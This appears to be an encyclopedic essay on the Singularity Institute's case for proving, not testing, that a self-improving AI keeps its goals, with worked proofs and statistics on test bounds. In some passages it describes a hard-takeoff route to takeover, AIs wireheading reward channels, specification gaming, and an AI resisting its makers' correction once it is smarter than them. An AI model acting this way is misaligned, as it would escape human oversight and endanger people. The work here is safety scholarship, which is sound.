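# Mathematical proof instead of testing as the standard for certifying Friendly AI

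## The Singularity Institute, self-improving AI and the meaning of proof

In the 2000s the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, held that if an AI would later rewrite itself into something far more capable, nobody could certify it as safe by watching it while it was still weak. Its makers would instead have to prove, in something close to the mathematical sense, that its goals would stay the same through every rewrite. This position is mainly the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and principal author, who reached it in stages. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a design document of nearly book length, still relied on other safeguards.

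### The Institute and its readers

Yudkowsky set up the Institute in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states in its published history that its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that giving such an AI humane values would be a problem, and most of the research effort then moved to that problem. MIRI dates its change of name to 2013, while Burden (2023) gives 2012 in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

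The Singularity Institute was tiny. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the Institute that should be read with some caution, the second full-time employee arrived in March 2004, and a fund drive later that year raised $35,000 in about three months. The donors were mainly transhumanists and futurists who feared rogue AI more than nuclear or biological weapons. The Institute also planned to write the AI itself. It started a programming language for it in July 2001, shelved the language within a year, and by 2005 was tentatively planning to use C++ or Java. Yudkowsky was therefore writing about the requirements of a safe design for people who intended to build one, including his own group.

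Much of the discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran as an offshoot of the futurist list Extropians. The questions and answers at the back of *Creating Friendly AI* came from years of exchanges on such lists. SL4 was still a natural place to reach the Institute's followers in September 2008, when Fox (2008) announced its annual conference there in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* and asked subscribers to blog about it.

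The Institute's audience later grew, and the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) claimed about 1,000 people at each conference and over 100,000 monthly visitors to LessWrong, the discussion site that developed from Yudkowsky's blog posts. By then the mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". The plan also listed empiricism, the testing of beliefs against reality, among the Institute's values, so the Institute doubted one particular use of tests, not experiment in general.

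### Self-modification, the intelligence explosion and takeoff

The Institute took its picture of the future from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good imagined a machine far better than any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations of the passage leave out that condition.

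Good's argument begins with a machine already far above human ability. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both at the Institute, begin with human-level AI that leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. In both cases, the explosion depends on how much further improvement each improvement allows the AI to make. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first human-made critical nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction would have died away if each neutron had given rise to fewer than one new neutron on average. The average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

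Yudkowsky added that uranium is not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy. The pile only illustrates how much the outcome depends on a multiplier. An AI's self-improvement will die out if each improvement leads to a smaller one, but will become the intelligence explosion Good described if each quickly leads to a much larger one.

Self-modification means that an AI rewrites its own code or builds a successor that replaces it. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, already did this in a primitive way. It consisted almost entirely of heuristics, or rules of thumb, written as LISP code. Some of these rules altered other rules, including those that made the alterations. Yudkowsky recounts that the rule "investigate extreme cases" became a rule to investigate cases close to extremes. Many alterations produced code that crashed, and Eurisko discarded the failures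 and kept running. Eurisko had no general intelligence. The Institute was concerned with what would happen if an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to handle a wide range of cognitive tasks, could modify itself with an understanding of its own design.

Takeoff is the period in which a self-improving AI goes from below human ability to far above it. In 2001 Yudkowsky distinguished a slow takeoff, lasting months or years, from a hard takeoff, lasting weeks or even hours. In his later sketch of a hard takeoff, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on far more computers. It becomes capable enough to work out how proteins fold, and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery, then uses that machinery to build faster processors.

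Yudkowsky thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely course, but he also had an engineering reason to plan for one. It is prudent to assume half the expected traffic when forecasting a toll bridge's revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, when calculating whether the bridge will stand. The prudent assumption for designing a safe AI was therefore that the AI would change drastically, direct the changes itself, and have no human help during them.

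### Friendly AI and goal stability

Yudkowsky called the AI to be built "Friendly AI", with a capital F to distinguish it from everyday friendliness. The definition changed over the decade. In 2001 it meant the production of actions that benefit and do not harm human beings, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans and in everything such an AI might later become. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used the term both for the field of knowledge and for its product, an AI created with specified motivations. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) added the requirement that a Friendly AI's benevolent motivations be "reliably stable under self-improvement".

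*Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and exterminates humanity by turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. That AI has done what it was told but is plainly not Friendly. In another example, a Friendly AI is in charge of traffic on a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. It would send cars to whichever side in fact produced fewer accidents, and nobody would have to program the answer in advance.

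Goal stability means that an AI's goals stay the same as it modifies itself. An AI with access to its own code could change its goals, but it would not necessarily want to. Yudkowsky and his co-authors wrote in 2010 that if someone offered Gandhi a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would probably refuse it, because at present he does not want people killed. They expected an AI to protect most goals in the same way, as long as it correctly foresaw what each change to itself would do. An AI with excellent goals could still lose them through its own programming mistake, and proof was meant to rule out such mistakes.

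### What a test shows and what a proof shows

Testing a system means running it under chosen conditions and comparing its behavior with what its makers wanted. A formal proof is a derivation from stated axioms in which a simple program can check every step. A proof about software starts from the axioms and a model of how the system works, and concludes that the system meets its specification, a formal statement of the property it should have. The conclusion holds for every run the model allows. A sorting routine, which takes a list of whole numbers and returns them in ascending order, is small enough to illustrate both methods.

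Suppose the routine sorts numbers the way many people arrange a hand of cards. It takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into a row that is already in order. To find the right place, it moves along the row from the smallest number and puts the new number just before the first one that is at least as large. Given the list 3, 1, 2, it builds 3, then 1 3, then 1 2 3.

A tester feeds this routine a thousand random lists, each of ten numbers between zero and about 4.3 billion (the range that fits in 32 binary digits), and every answer is correct. The tester now knows that the actual program, running on a physical chip with physical memory, worked on those thousand lists. But there are about 2 × 10^96 possible lists of ten such numbers, and any conclusion about the rest assumes that they resemble the sample.

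Tests on a thousand random lists may not reveal a fault. Suppose the routine mistakenly discards any number equal to one already in the row. Random lists drawn from such a wide range almost never repeat a number, and the chance that even one of the thousand does is about 1 in 95,000, so the faulty routine would almost certainly pass. A tester who thought of repeated numbers would catch the fault at once with the list 5, 5, so the outcome depends heavily on who chooses the test conditions and what occurs to them.

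The proof begins with the specification, which needs two clauses. For every finite list of whole numbers, the output must be in ascending order (with equal numbers side by side), and it must contain exactly the numbers of the input, each as many times as before. The main step is to show that inserting a number *x* into an ordered row always yields an ordered row that holds *x* and everything the row held already. If the row is empty, the result is *x* alone, and there is nothing to put out of order. If the row is not empty, call its smallest number *y*. There are two cases:

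- When *x* is less than or equal to *y*, the routine puts *x* at the front, and the row stays in order because nothing in it is smaller than *y*.
- When *x* is greater than *y*, the routine leaves *y* at the front and inserts *x* into the remainder. The remainder is a shorter row, so the claim already holds for it by the same reasoning, and everything in it, *x* included, is at least as large as *y*.

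This reasoning from each length to the next is mathematical induction. Starting with an empty row and applying the result once for each number in the list proves the specification for lists of any length, without running the program. For the faulty routine, the proof fails where *x* equals *y*, because the number disappears and no valid step leads to the second clause.

When a formal proof is written out in full, each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so checking it takes no insight and a very short program can do it. Yudkowsky considered this ease of checking very important, and engineers already relied on it for chips that they could not patch after sale.

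The proof takes its model of the machine and its specification as given, so it doesn't rule out errors in either. The model assumed that the machine compares numbers correctly and that memory never runs out and keeps whatever the program puts there. If radiation flips a bit, or the list is too long for the computer, the output may be wrong even though the theorem is still true. The specification can also miss what people wanted. Without its second clause, a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Even with both clauses, the routine is no use to a customer who wanted the largest number first.

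A self-improving AI changes its own code, so a proof about "every run" has to cover runs in which the program replaces itself and the replacement may replace itself again. The specification would require the goals to stay the same through each replacement. Friendly AI also needs the right goals. A specification that required only stable goals would be as incomplete as the sorting specification with one clause, because an AI that kept a harmful goal forever would satisfy it.

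The proof was meant to cover what an AI is trying to do, not to guarantee good results in the world. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this distinction with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Inspecting Deep Blue could not have established that it would win, but might have shown that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. They hoped for strong guarantees of this kind, including about how an AI rewrites itself, because code runs on a chip that behaves almost perfectly predictably. If a tactic fails in the world, the AI can revise its beliefs and try something else. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft offered machine-checked proof as "one way" an AI might keep its goals knowably stable, but did not explore the details.

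## From layered safeguards to a demand for proof, 2001 to 2008

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted an AI with many overlapping safeguards. He then concluded that his earlier plans would have ended in disaster, and by 2005 he wanted a theorem that covered every later version of the AI's code.

### The safeguards of 2001

Early in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined perfect software whose designers would know for certain that it was perfectly reliable, for reasons they could easily explain to people who don't program. It would also run on an unreliable 1980s processor and have a telepathic user interface. A perfect Friendly AI would likewise create no risk at all. A few pages later, he turned from this fantasy to designs that somebody might actually build. The book has no chapter on proof or formal verification.

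Because his definition of Friendliness at that time covered only "external behaviors", any internal design that produced the right ones would do, with two restrictions. Designers could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because a safeguard of that kind works at first and fails later. They also had to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. The remaining safeguards were ones that the AI would have its own reasons to keep:

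- Layered mistake detection puts several checks between an idea and the action, so that one check may catch an honest error that another has missed.
- Injunctions are rules that the AI follows without working out afresh, in each case, whether breaking them would do more good. The strictest cover acts where an AI that sees a reason to break the rule has more likely made a mistake than found a real exception.
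- Unity of will means that the AI treats the programmers' corrections as part of its own effort to be Friendly, and not as moves by an opponent.
- Wisdom tournaments are trials in which the AI faces simulated problems harder than it expects to meet, sometimes with part of its own defenses switched off.
- "Singularity-safing" prepares for a sudden takeoff (the Singularity is the futurists' name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence). It includes a controlled ascent, in which an AI that finds itself improving very fast holds back until the programmers have caught up.

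Wisdom tournaments and controlled ascent are forms of staged testing, so Yudkowsky still expected to learn something useful by watching the AI as it grew. But everything on this list is part of a program that the AI can rewrite, so an injunction protects people only while each new version of the AI keeps it. Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly AI would want to keep its safeguards, but he had not derived this from any actual code.

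He also wanted the AI to be able to outgrow its makers' ideas. If a later researcher wrote a book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better underlying philosophy, a perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself along the lines of that book. It would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was. This made it harder to say what should stay the same as the AI rewrote itself, since it could not be a fixed list of the programmers' opinions.

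### The change of mind in 2002

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would have done if anyone had implemented them. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI but had not stopped to solve it. He thought this was partly because he wanted to be able to tell people he was ready to start coding.

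He had made careful arguments for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake. One was that a slower project would lose to less careful rivals. In 2002 he concluded that such arguments had no effect on the outcome. Someone may have excellent reasons for stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, but if there is one, it will still go off. He now thought the only policy that could have saved him was to refuse to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe".

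The essay does not mention proof. It explains why Yudkowsky raised the standard of knowledge he required before building anything, but not how anyone could meet that standard. He wrote it six years after the event, when he already held the later view, so his account may make the change look cleaner than it was. His papers and messages from 2004 and 2005 confirm the direction of the change. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he called his previous aim "low-precision Friendly AI" and wrote that his past failures had so far kept him from writing code.

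The same comments contain an early dispute over whether the new standard was practical. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that Yudkowsky's small group was unlikely to finish first, because it had chosen a harder version of the problem and allowed itself fewer methods. If somebody else's AI killed people before then, a provably safe design would be of little use to them. Legg preferred to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whatever its design.

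Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI problems are AGI problems in which the designer has ruled out large parts of the solution space as unstable. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, compared Legg's last-minute safety measures to finding ten more bits of a 150-bit key when one already has the first hundred, which is useless without the other forty. He wrote that provability was "about knowing what you are doing". He argued that a plan its makers knew to have a 1% chance of success would count as "provably" safe with 1% chance, and that they should use it if doom was otherwise 99.9% likely.

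Yudkowsky wrote that on reading this he had wondered "Who's channeling me?", so it is fair evidence of what he meant. It also shows how loosely people used the word "proof", since a well-founded estimate that a plan has a 1% chance of working is not a mathematical proof. Nesov kept the stricter sense for one part of the problem, showing that the algorithm, on reliable hardware, does what its designers intended and still does so after a trillion steps.

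### An invariant in a self-modifying goal system

By May 2004 Yudkowsky had given the new standard a technical form. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided Friendly AI into three problems and graded their theoretical difficulty:

1. Maintain "a well-specified abstract invariant" in a goal system that modifies itself. He called this relatively straightforward in theory.
2. Choose something nice to do with the AI. He put this about midway in difficulty.
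3. Design a framework for an invariant that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species. He called this "the hard part".

An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every later step preserves. In the card-sorting routine, one invariant is that the row of numbers is in order before and after each insertion. In a self-modifying AI, the steps are rewrites, and the invariant is whatever must be true of the goal system after each rewrite.

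Yudkowsky wanted the AI to carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The procedure for working this out had to be able to rewrite or even replace itself if the extrapolated volition called for it. The invariant therefore had to be abstract, a description that very different programs could satisfy rather than a fixed block of code. This would also leave room for the AI to correct its makers, as Yudkowsky had wanted in 2001.

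Yudkowsky compared these three problems with the much easier task of wiping out humanity, and two of his recipes for that are relevant to proof. One is to build a system whose self-modification is probabilistic and has no fixed target, as in directed evolution. The other is to achieve deductive self-improvement, in which each rewrite keeps the invariant with a probability of about 100%, without understanding what the invariant actually specifies. This second system would have the flawless goal stability that Yudkowsky required, but it could still destroy humanity. An AI whose invariant refers to a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers representing its total reward, and one trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

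He also kept the older kind of safeguard. If a young Friendly AI found human wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, it was to leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown.

### The definition of January 2005

The 2004 essay did not explain how anyone would know that an AI kept its invariant. Yudkowsky (2005) took up this question in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list on 21 January. He called a model "technical" if it made sharp predictions, assigning most of its probability to a small range of possible outcomes. For example, a technical weather forecast might predict 14 degrees, give or take one, rather than anything between frost and a heatwave.

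To be assured of Friendliness, the designers would need an accurate technical model of the AI that puts "essentially *all*" of its probability on Friendly outcomes, given the starting data, the starting code, and chips that behaved as their designer said they did. Yudkowsky also wanted the model to include some probability of error in the transistors and in the chip's specification, and he wanted a design that a single flipped bit could not destroy. He cited *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's book on molecular machinery, as an example of the arithmetic. In it, Drexler combines the uncertain behavior of individual atoms into a logic unit with a failure probability of 10^-64.

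To get this assurance, the designers would write the technical model out explicitly and ask the AI to verify its own code. Yudkowsky then gave a technical definition of Friendliness as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys", where an optimizer is anything that steers events towards some target. Four years earlier he had defined Friendliness by the behavior an observer would see, but the new definition made it a provable property of the program.

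He added at once that this did nothing to pick the right invariant. A programmer writes a formula and hopes it matches what they intend, and Yudkowsky called this link between intention and design weak and unverifiable. He wanted the AI to check it too. The theory would describe the programmers, including their fallibility, as part of the process that produced the AI, and the AI would examine that whole process and report anything a human would call a mistake. He hoped for "say, 90% probability" from this check, rather than the near-certainty he wanted for the chips. He was still trying to work out how to do it.

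The message ends with four problems instead of the three from 2004, because the "relatively straightforward" one has been split into the first two. The first is to specify a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible. The second is to design an optimizer that, given an invariant, proves that it follows that invariant. The third is to find a formal procedure for translating a human intention into an invariant, and the fourth is to "intend something good". Yudkowsky allowed the optimizer's proof to be conditional, so it might show only that the optimizer is stable if Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent.

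### Provably correct rewrites

In September 2005 Yudkowsky wrote another mailing-list message, which is clearer about what the AI would be proving. MIRI later added several quotations, including a passage from this message, to its 2013 post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Yudkowsky wrote that no known algorithm could by itself prove a processor design correct within the age of the universe. Engineers still had machine-verified proofs of such designs because people chose the lemmas, the intermediate results that break a long proof into manageable parts.

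He hoped that "provably correct rewrites" would become manageable in the same way once the AI was at least as good at deductive reasoning as a human mathematician. The AI would then choose its own lemmas. He granted that this might be as hard as building an AI, but noted that building one was already the plan. He valued proof because it stays reliable over a very large number of steps, though he did not claim the result would be certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

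Yudkowsky's wording in 2008 was looser. In an October blog post, he used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it. In a comment the same month, he wrote of a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves", which at least specifies that the proof applies to self-improvement.

The strongest demand for proof came in December 2008, during Yudkowsky's long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how an AI takeoff would go. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky described three courses he thought possible. Programmers with only partial insight might create a mind that improves itself by trial and error until it runs away from them, which was his nightmare. They might create one that cannot really handle self-modification, so they have to keep improving it themselves. Or programmers with strong insight into intelligence might deliberately create a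 mind that modifies itself with "deterministic precision", through "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He saw no other way to hit a target as narrow as Friendly AI. Two years earlier he had called machine-checked proof "one way" for an AI to stay stable.

"Provably noncatastrophic" is a weaker condition than "provably correct", and Yudkowsky accepted either. Suppose an AI rewrites its planning code to make it faster, and the new code turns out slower. The rewrite is incorrect, but it can still be noncatastrophic if it leaves the AI's goals unchanged and breaks nothing vital. An AI that could prove only the weaker claim could still improve itself by experiment, as long as each experiment was provably harmless to its goals.

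Yudkowsky expected proof to slow such an AI down. At some points, under its own standards, it would have to stop improving itself because its goal system was not yet "verified enough". The controlled ascent of 2001 was similar, except that the AI would wait for its programmers to catch up rather than for verification.

### Three readings of "provable"

Supporters and critics often summed this up as a demand for "provably Friendly" AI, though MIRI could not find Yudkowsky using that exact phrase. The phrase can mean that the designers prove the AI will behave well in the world, that they prove facts about its internal structure, or that the AI proves to itself that a rewrite keeps its goals.

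AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who in 2001 had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, came close to the first of these in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010). He understood the Institute to believe that an advanced AGI without "a provably Friendly architecture" would probably end up with values that would not keep human beings happy, or even around. The word "architecture" suggests a proof about the system's structure, but in Goertzel's summary good results in the world depend on that proof.

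The best support for reading Yudkowsky as demanding a proof about behavior is his January 2005 message, where he writes of Friendly outcomes. But the model he described there is "calibrated and confirmed", which means that somebody has checked its predictions against reality, and a mathematical theorem needs no such check. The Deep Blue comparison, with its distinction between aims and results, also counts against this reading.

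A proof by the designers about internal structure fits the first problem of 2004 and the definition of January 2005, where "you" prove that the optimizer obeys the invariant. MIRI also thought Yudkowsky probably had this in mind. But in his most specific passages, the AI does the proving. In the January message he asks for an optimizer that "proves itself to follow the invariant", in the September message he makes rewrites depend on the AI's own deductive ability, and in the December 2008 post he describes a mind that modifies itself with precision. A later post on the same research, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, uses the more cautious phrase "something-like-proof" and places it in the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip.

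These last two readings are compatible, and Yudkowsky needed both. The designers cannot check the later rewrites, because by then the AI would be writing code they could not understand. But before they switch it on, they can try to prove that it will accept a rewrite only if it has found a new proof for that rewrite.

Goertzel had described a problem similar to this version a few months before his criticism. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel 2010), he credited Yudkowsky with the problem of "provably Friendly AI" but preferred to ask how an AGI could keep its initial goal system while revising itself into something its creators could no longer understand. He called an AGI that could do this "provably steadfast". This is close to the first problem in Yudkowsky's 2004 list.

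### The theorem written out

None of these texts states the theorem in symbols, but together they supply most of its parts. Let A₀ be the AI's program when the designers start it, A₁ the program after the first rewrite, and Aₙ the program after *n* rewrites. Let *g* be the goal that the designers want to preserve, and T the formal theory (axioms and rules of inference) in which the AI writes its proofs. The invariant, Inv, is then a condition that a program P may or may not meet. P meets it when both of these are true:

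- P represents the goal *g* and uses it to choose what to do.
- P replaces itself with another program Q only after finding a proof in T that Q meets Inv.

The second clause mentions the condition that it helps to define. Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referring conditions, so this is not a vicious circle. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. Code: the program and data at the start are exactly A₀, and the designers have proved that A₀ meets Inv.
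2. Hardware: the chip runs each program as written, and the program changes only through rewrites that the AI itself makes.
3. Goal representation: the formula for *g* inside the program refers to what the designers meant, and continues to do so.
4. Soundness: whenever T proves that a program meets Inv, the program really does meet it.

Aₙ therefore meets Inv for every *n*. The proof is by induction, as with the sorting routine. A₀ meets Inv by the first assumption. If Aₙ meets Inv, it replaces itself only with a program that T proves to meet Inv. Because T is sound, that program does meet Inv, so Aₙ₊₁ meets it too.

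For many invariants it is enough to assume that T is consistent. Suppose Inv is the claim that a program never does a certain thing on any input, and T proves this of a program that in fact does it at some step. The run up to that step is finite, so T, if it includes ordinary arithmetic, can also prove that the violation happens, which would make T inconsistent. A consistent T therefore never proves such an invariant falsely, which explains how Yudkowsky could be content with a proof of stability that held only if Peano arithmetic was consistent. To drop that condition and establish the whole conclusion using T alone, an AI would need T to prove that its own proofs are sound, which Löb's theorem prevents.

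The induction does not use the assumption about goal representation. It would work even if *g* were only a string of symbols, so the theorem can hold while the goal drifts away from what anyone wanted. Yudkowsky illustrated this in January 2005 with AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which acts to maximize the reward it receives. He imagined a version that could physically exist and that provably kept the invariant "maximize reward channel". Its designers take "reward channel" to mean a big green button. The AI alters the channel so that the words refer to an internal counter, which it can increase at will. The formal definition still fits and the theorem still holds, but the designers have "proved something unhelpful". If the formula still referred to the button, the AI would rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum, with no regard for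 human lives.

Because of this gap, the theorem alone cannot give the assurance Yudkowsky asked for at the start of the same message. Let ε be the probability that the hardware fails in a way that matters during the AI's life, and let *p* be the probability that an AI which keeps *g* throughout brings about Friendly outcomes. Under the other assumptions, the probability of Friendly outcomes is then at least about (1 − ε) × *p*, which is practically equal to *p* if ε is as small as Drexler's 10^-64. But *p* depends on whether the formula captures what the programmers meant, and Yudkowsky hoped for about a 90% chance that it would. The assurance would therefore also be about 90%, well short of "essentially all", unless a goal that missed their meaning happened to turn out well anyway.

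## Why tests passed during development were held not to certify an AI

Yudkowsky (2006) thought that building an AI in stages and watching how it behaves would not tell its makers enough about whether it will keep its goals. If it did, there would be little reason to attempt a proof, which would be very hard. He gave his reasons in the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2008.

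### The argument from a change of context

Yudkowsky used the term "technical failure" for a program that runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers think it does. His example came from a 2001 article by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky asked whether the trained machine would put a microscopic picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. If it did, a superintelligence with those values might fill the galaxy with such pictures.

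His argument against relying on tests has five premises:

1. An AI's behavior during its tests fits more than one goal. Training selects a rule that sorts the examples correctly, and many different rules would do so.
2. In the developmental stage, when the programmers are still smarter than the AI and can change its code without its consent, the AI can satisfy its goal only in the ways they intend. If it wants to produce smiles, it has to do the tasks that people set it.
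3. Later it has options that no test contained. With its own molecular machinery, it can make tiny smiling faces by the trillion.
4. By then it can resist correction. If its goals lead it to do something its makers did not foresee, it may fight their attempts to change it, and an AI smarter than a human being would probably win.
5. The passage from the one stage to the other may be sudden, so the makers can't count on a period in which the fault is visible and they can still repair it.

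An AI may therefore work well throughout its development and then cause a catastrophe once it is smarter than its programmers. This can happen without the AI deceiving anyone or changing its goal. The goal looked right during development only because the AI had no way to satisfy it except the one its makers intended.

A superintelligence would not necessarily correct the mistake even if it understood what its makers had meant. Programmers don't give the code to the AI to review, because "the code *is* the AI". Yudkowsky allowed that somebody might write code that makes an AI care whether its programmers made a mistake, but he considered this a major technical problem in its own right.

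Checking the AI on fresh examples helps only if they differ from the training examples in the way that matters. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which he said might be apocryphal, about a neural network trained to recognize photographs of camouflaged tanks. The network passed a check on 100 new photographs, but it turned out to have learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

The second premise is too strong as a general rule. Weak systems often satisfy their goals in ways nobody intended, and the AI company DeepMind has collected examples under the name "specification gaming". Developers can learn from such cases early on that a goal is wrong. But the argument still holds if there is even one disastrous way of satisfying the goal that only a powerful AI could carry out, because correcting all the smaller failures would not reveal it.

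### How sudden the change might be

For the fifth premise, Yudkowsky returned to Fermi's nuclear pile. The physicists had added graphite and uranium slowly and steadily, and Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. The last layer was like the others, but it took the pile past the threshold. Yudkowsky thought there might likewise be a huge difference between an AI in which each self-improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one in which it triggers 1.0006.

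A short test might miss this difference. If the multiplier stays constant, a single first improvement leads to about 0.94 improvements in the 100th round in the weaker AI and 1.06 in the stronger, which would be difficult to tell apart. By the 10,000th round, the figures are about 0.0025 and 400. A real AI's multiplier would presumably not stay constant, so these figures can't be used to estimate how long a takeoff would last.

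Yudkowsky gave other reasons to expect a leap. Natural selection had worked on our ancestors fairly steadily for millions of years, yet their abilities rose sharply once their intelligence crossed some threshold. A promising prototype might attract $100 million and run on a thousand times as much hardware, though he doubted that this would make it a thousand times as intelligent. He also thought that a "village idiot" and Einstein, whom people place at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, are close together compared with the whole range of possible minds, so an AI might pass quickly from one to the other.

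None of this shows that a takeoff would be sudden. Yudkowsky planned for large leaps partly out of caution, as in his toll bridge example. He also said that assuming such leaps discouraged people from building an AI they did not understand. If slow improvement had been more dangerous, he would have demanded a plan that still worked if an AI stayed near human level for years.

He concluded that no technique for Friendly AI should depend on the programmers being able to monitor or rewrite the AI against its will, or to keep control of a reward button. The "indispensable protection" was an AI that did not want to hurt people. He did not say it should be the only protection, so tests could still serve as an additional precaution.

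### What a run of passed tests is worth

A clean test record puts a statistical upper bound on an AI's failure rate. Suppose that the AI fails each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it passes all *N* of them is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, that rate is roughly 3/*N*. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three.

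If an AI passes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. The bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the trials. It also requires the trials to be independent, so 3,000 slight variations on one test provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate tests.

Now suppose that a share *q* of the situations the AI meets later are of a kind that the tests never included, and that it fails in a fraction *f* of those. Its overall failure rate is (1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *f*. The trials put a limit on *p* but none on *f*, which could be as high as 1. If one later situation in a hundred is of the new kind, the bounds are as follows:

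| Trials without a failure | Upper bound in tested conditions | Upper bound overall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.099% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0099% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

Increasing the number of trials from 3,000 to 3 million lowers the bound in tested conditions a thousandfold but barely changes the overall bound, which can't fall below 1% unless the testers also try the new kind of situation. They may not know what that situation is, just as the person testing the sorting routine may not have thought of repeated numbers. Some tests are also impossible to run, because nobody can give an AI real control of the galaxy to see what it does. The testers don't know *q*, so in practice they couldn't calculate the right-hand column.

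Setting *f* at 1 assumes the worst case, and engineers do not usually assume the worst about everything they haven't tested. They test a beam under some loads and can calculate how it will behave under others, because they have a theory of why beams hold and so know which differences matter. Someone who understood an AI's goals equally well could also extrapolate from its tests. Yudkowsky complained that the makers of trained networks did not know which rule a network had learned, and so had no basis for extrapolating.

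Even the bound for tested conditions may be too weak. A 0.1% failure rate is high when a single failure could be fatal, and an AI that makes a million changes to itself needs a far lower failure rate for each change.

### Hibbard's defense of reinforcement learning

Hibbard objected when Yudkowsky circulated the draft for comment, and they argued about it in June 2006 on SL4 and several other mailing lists, under the subject line *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard's proposal used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from rewards and penalties. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused this general framework with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network of the tank story. In his view, a failure of that algorithm did not count against reinforcement learning as a whole, which also included evolution and the scientific method.

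He also found the smiley-face scenario contradictory because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. Even simple neural networks could learn that distinction.

In his first answer, on 6 June, Yudkowsky (2006) denied that the problem was specific to one algorithm. He argued that a young AI can't fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, so nobody ever corrects it for that. Once it is a superintelligence, the programmers' "frantic frowns" are outweighed by the vast number of smiley faces it can make. He added that Hibbard could always appeal to another algorithm that lacked the problem, but had not produced one.

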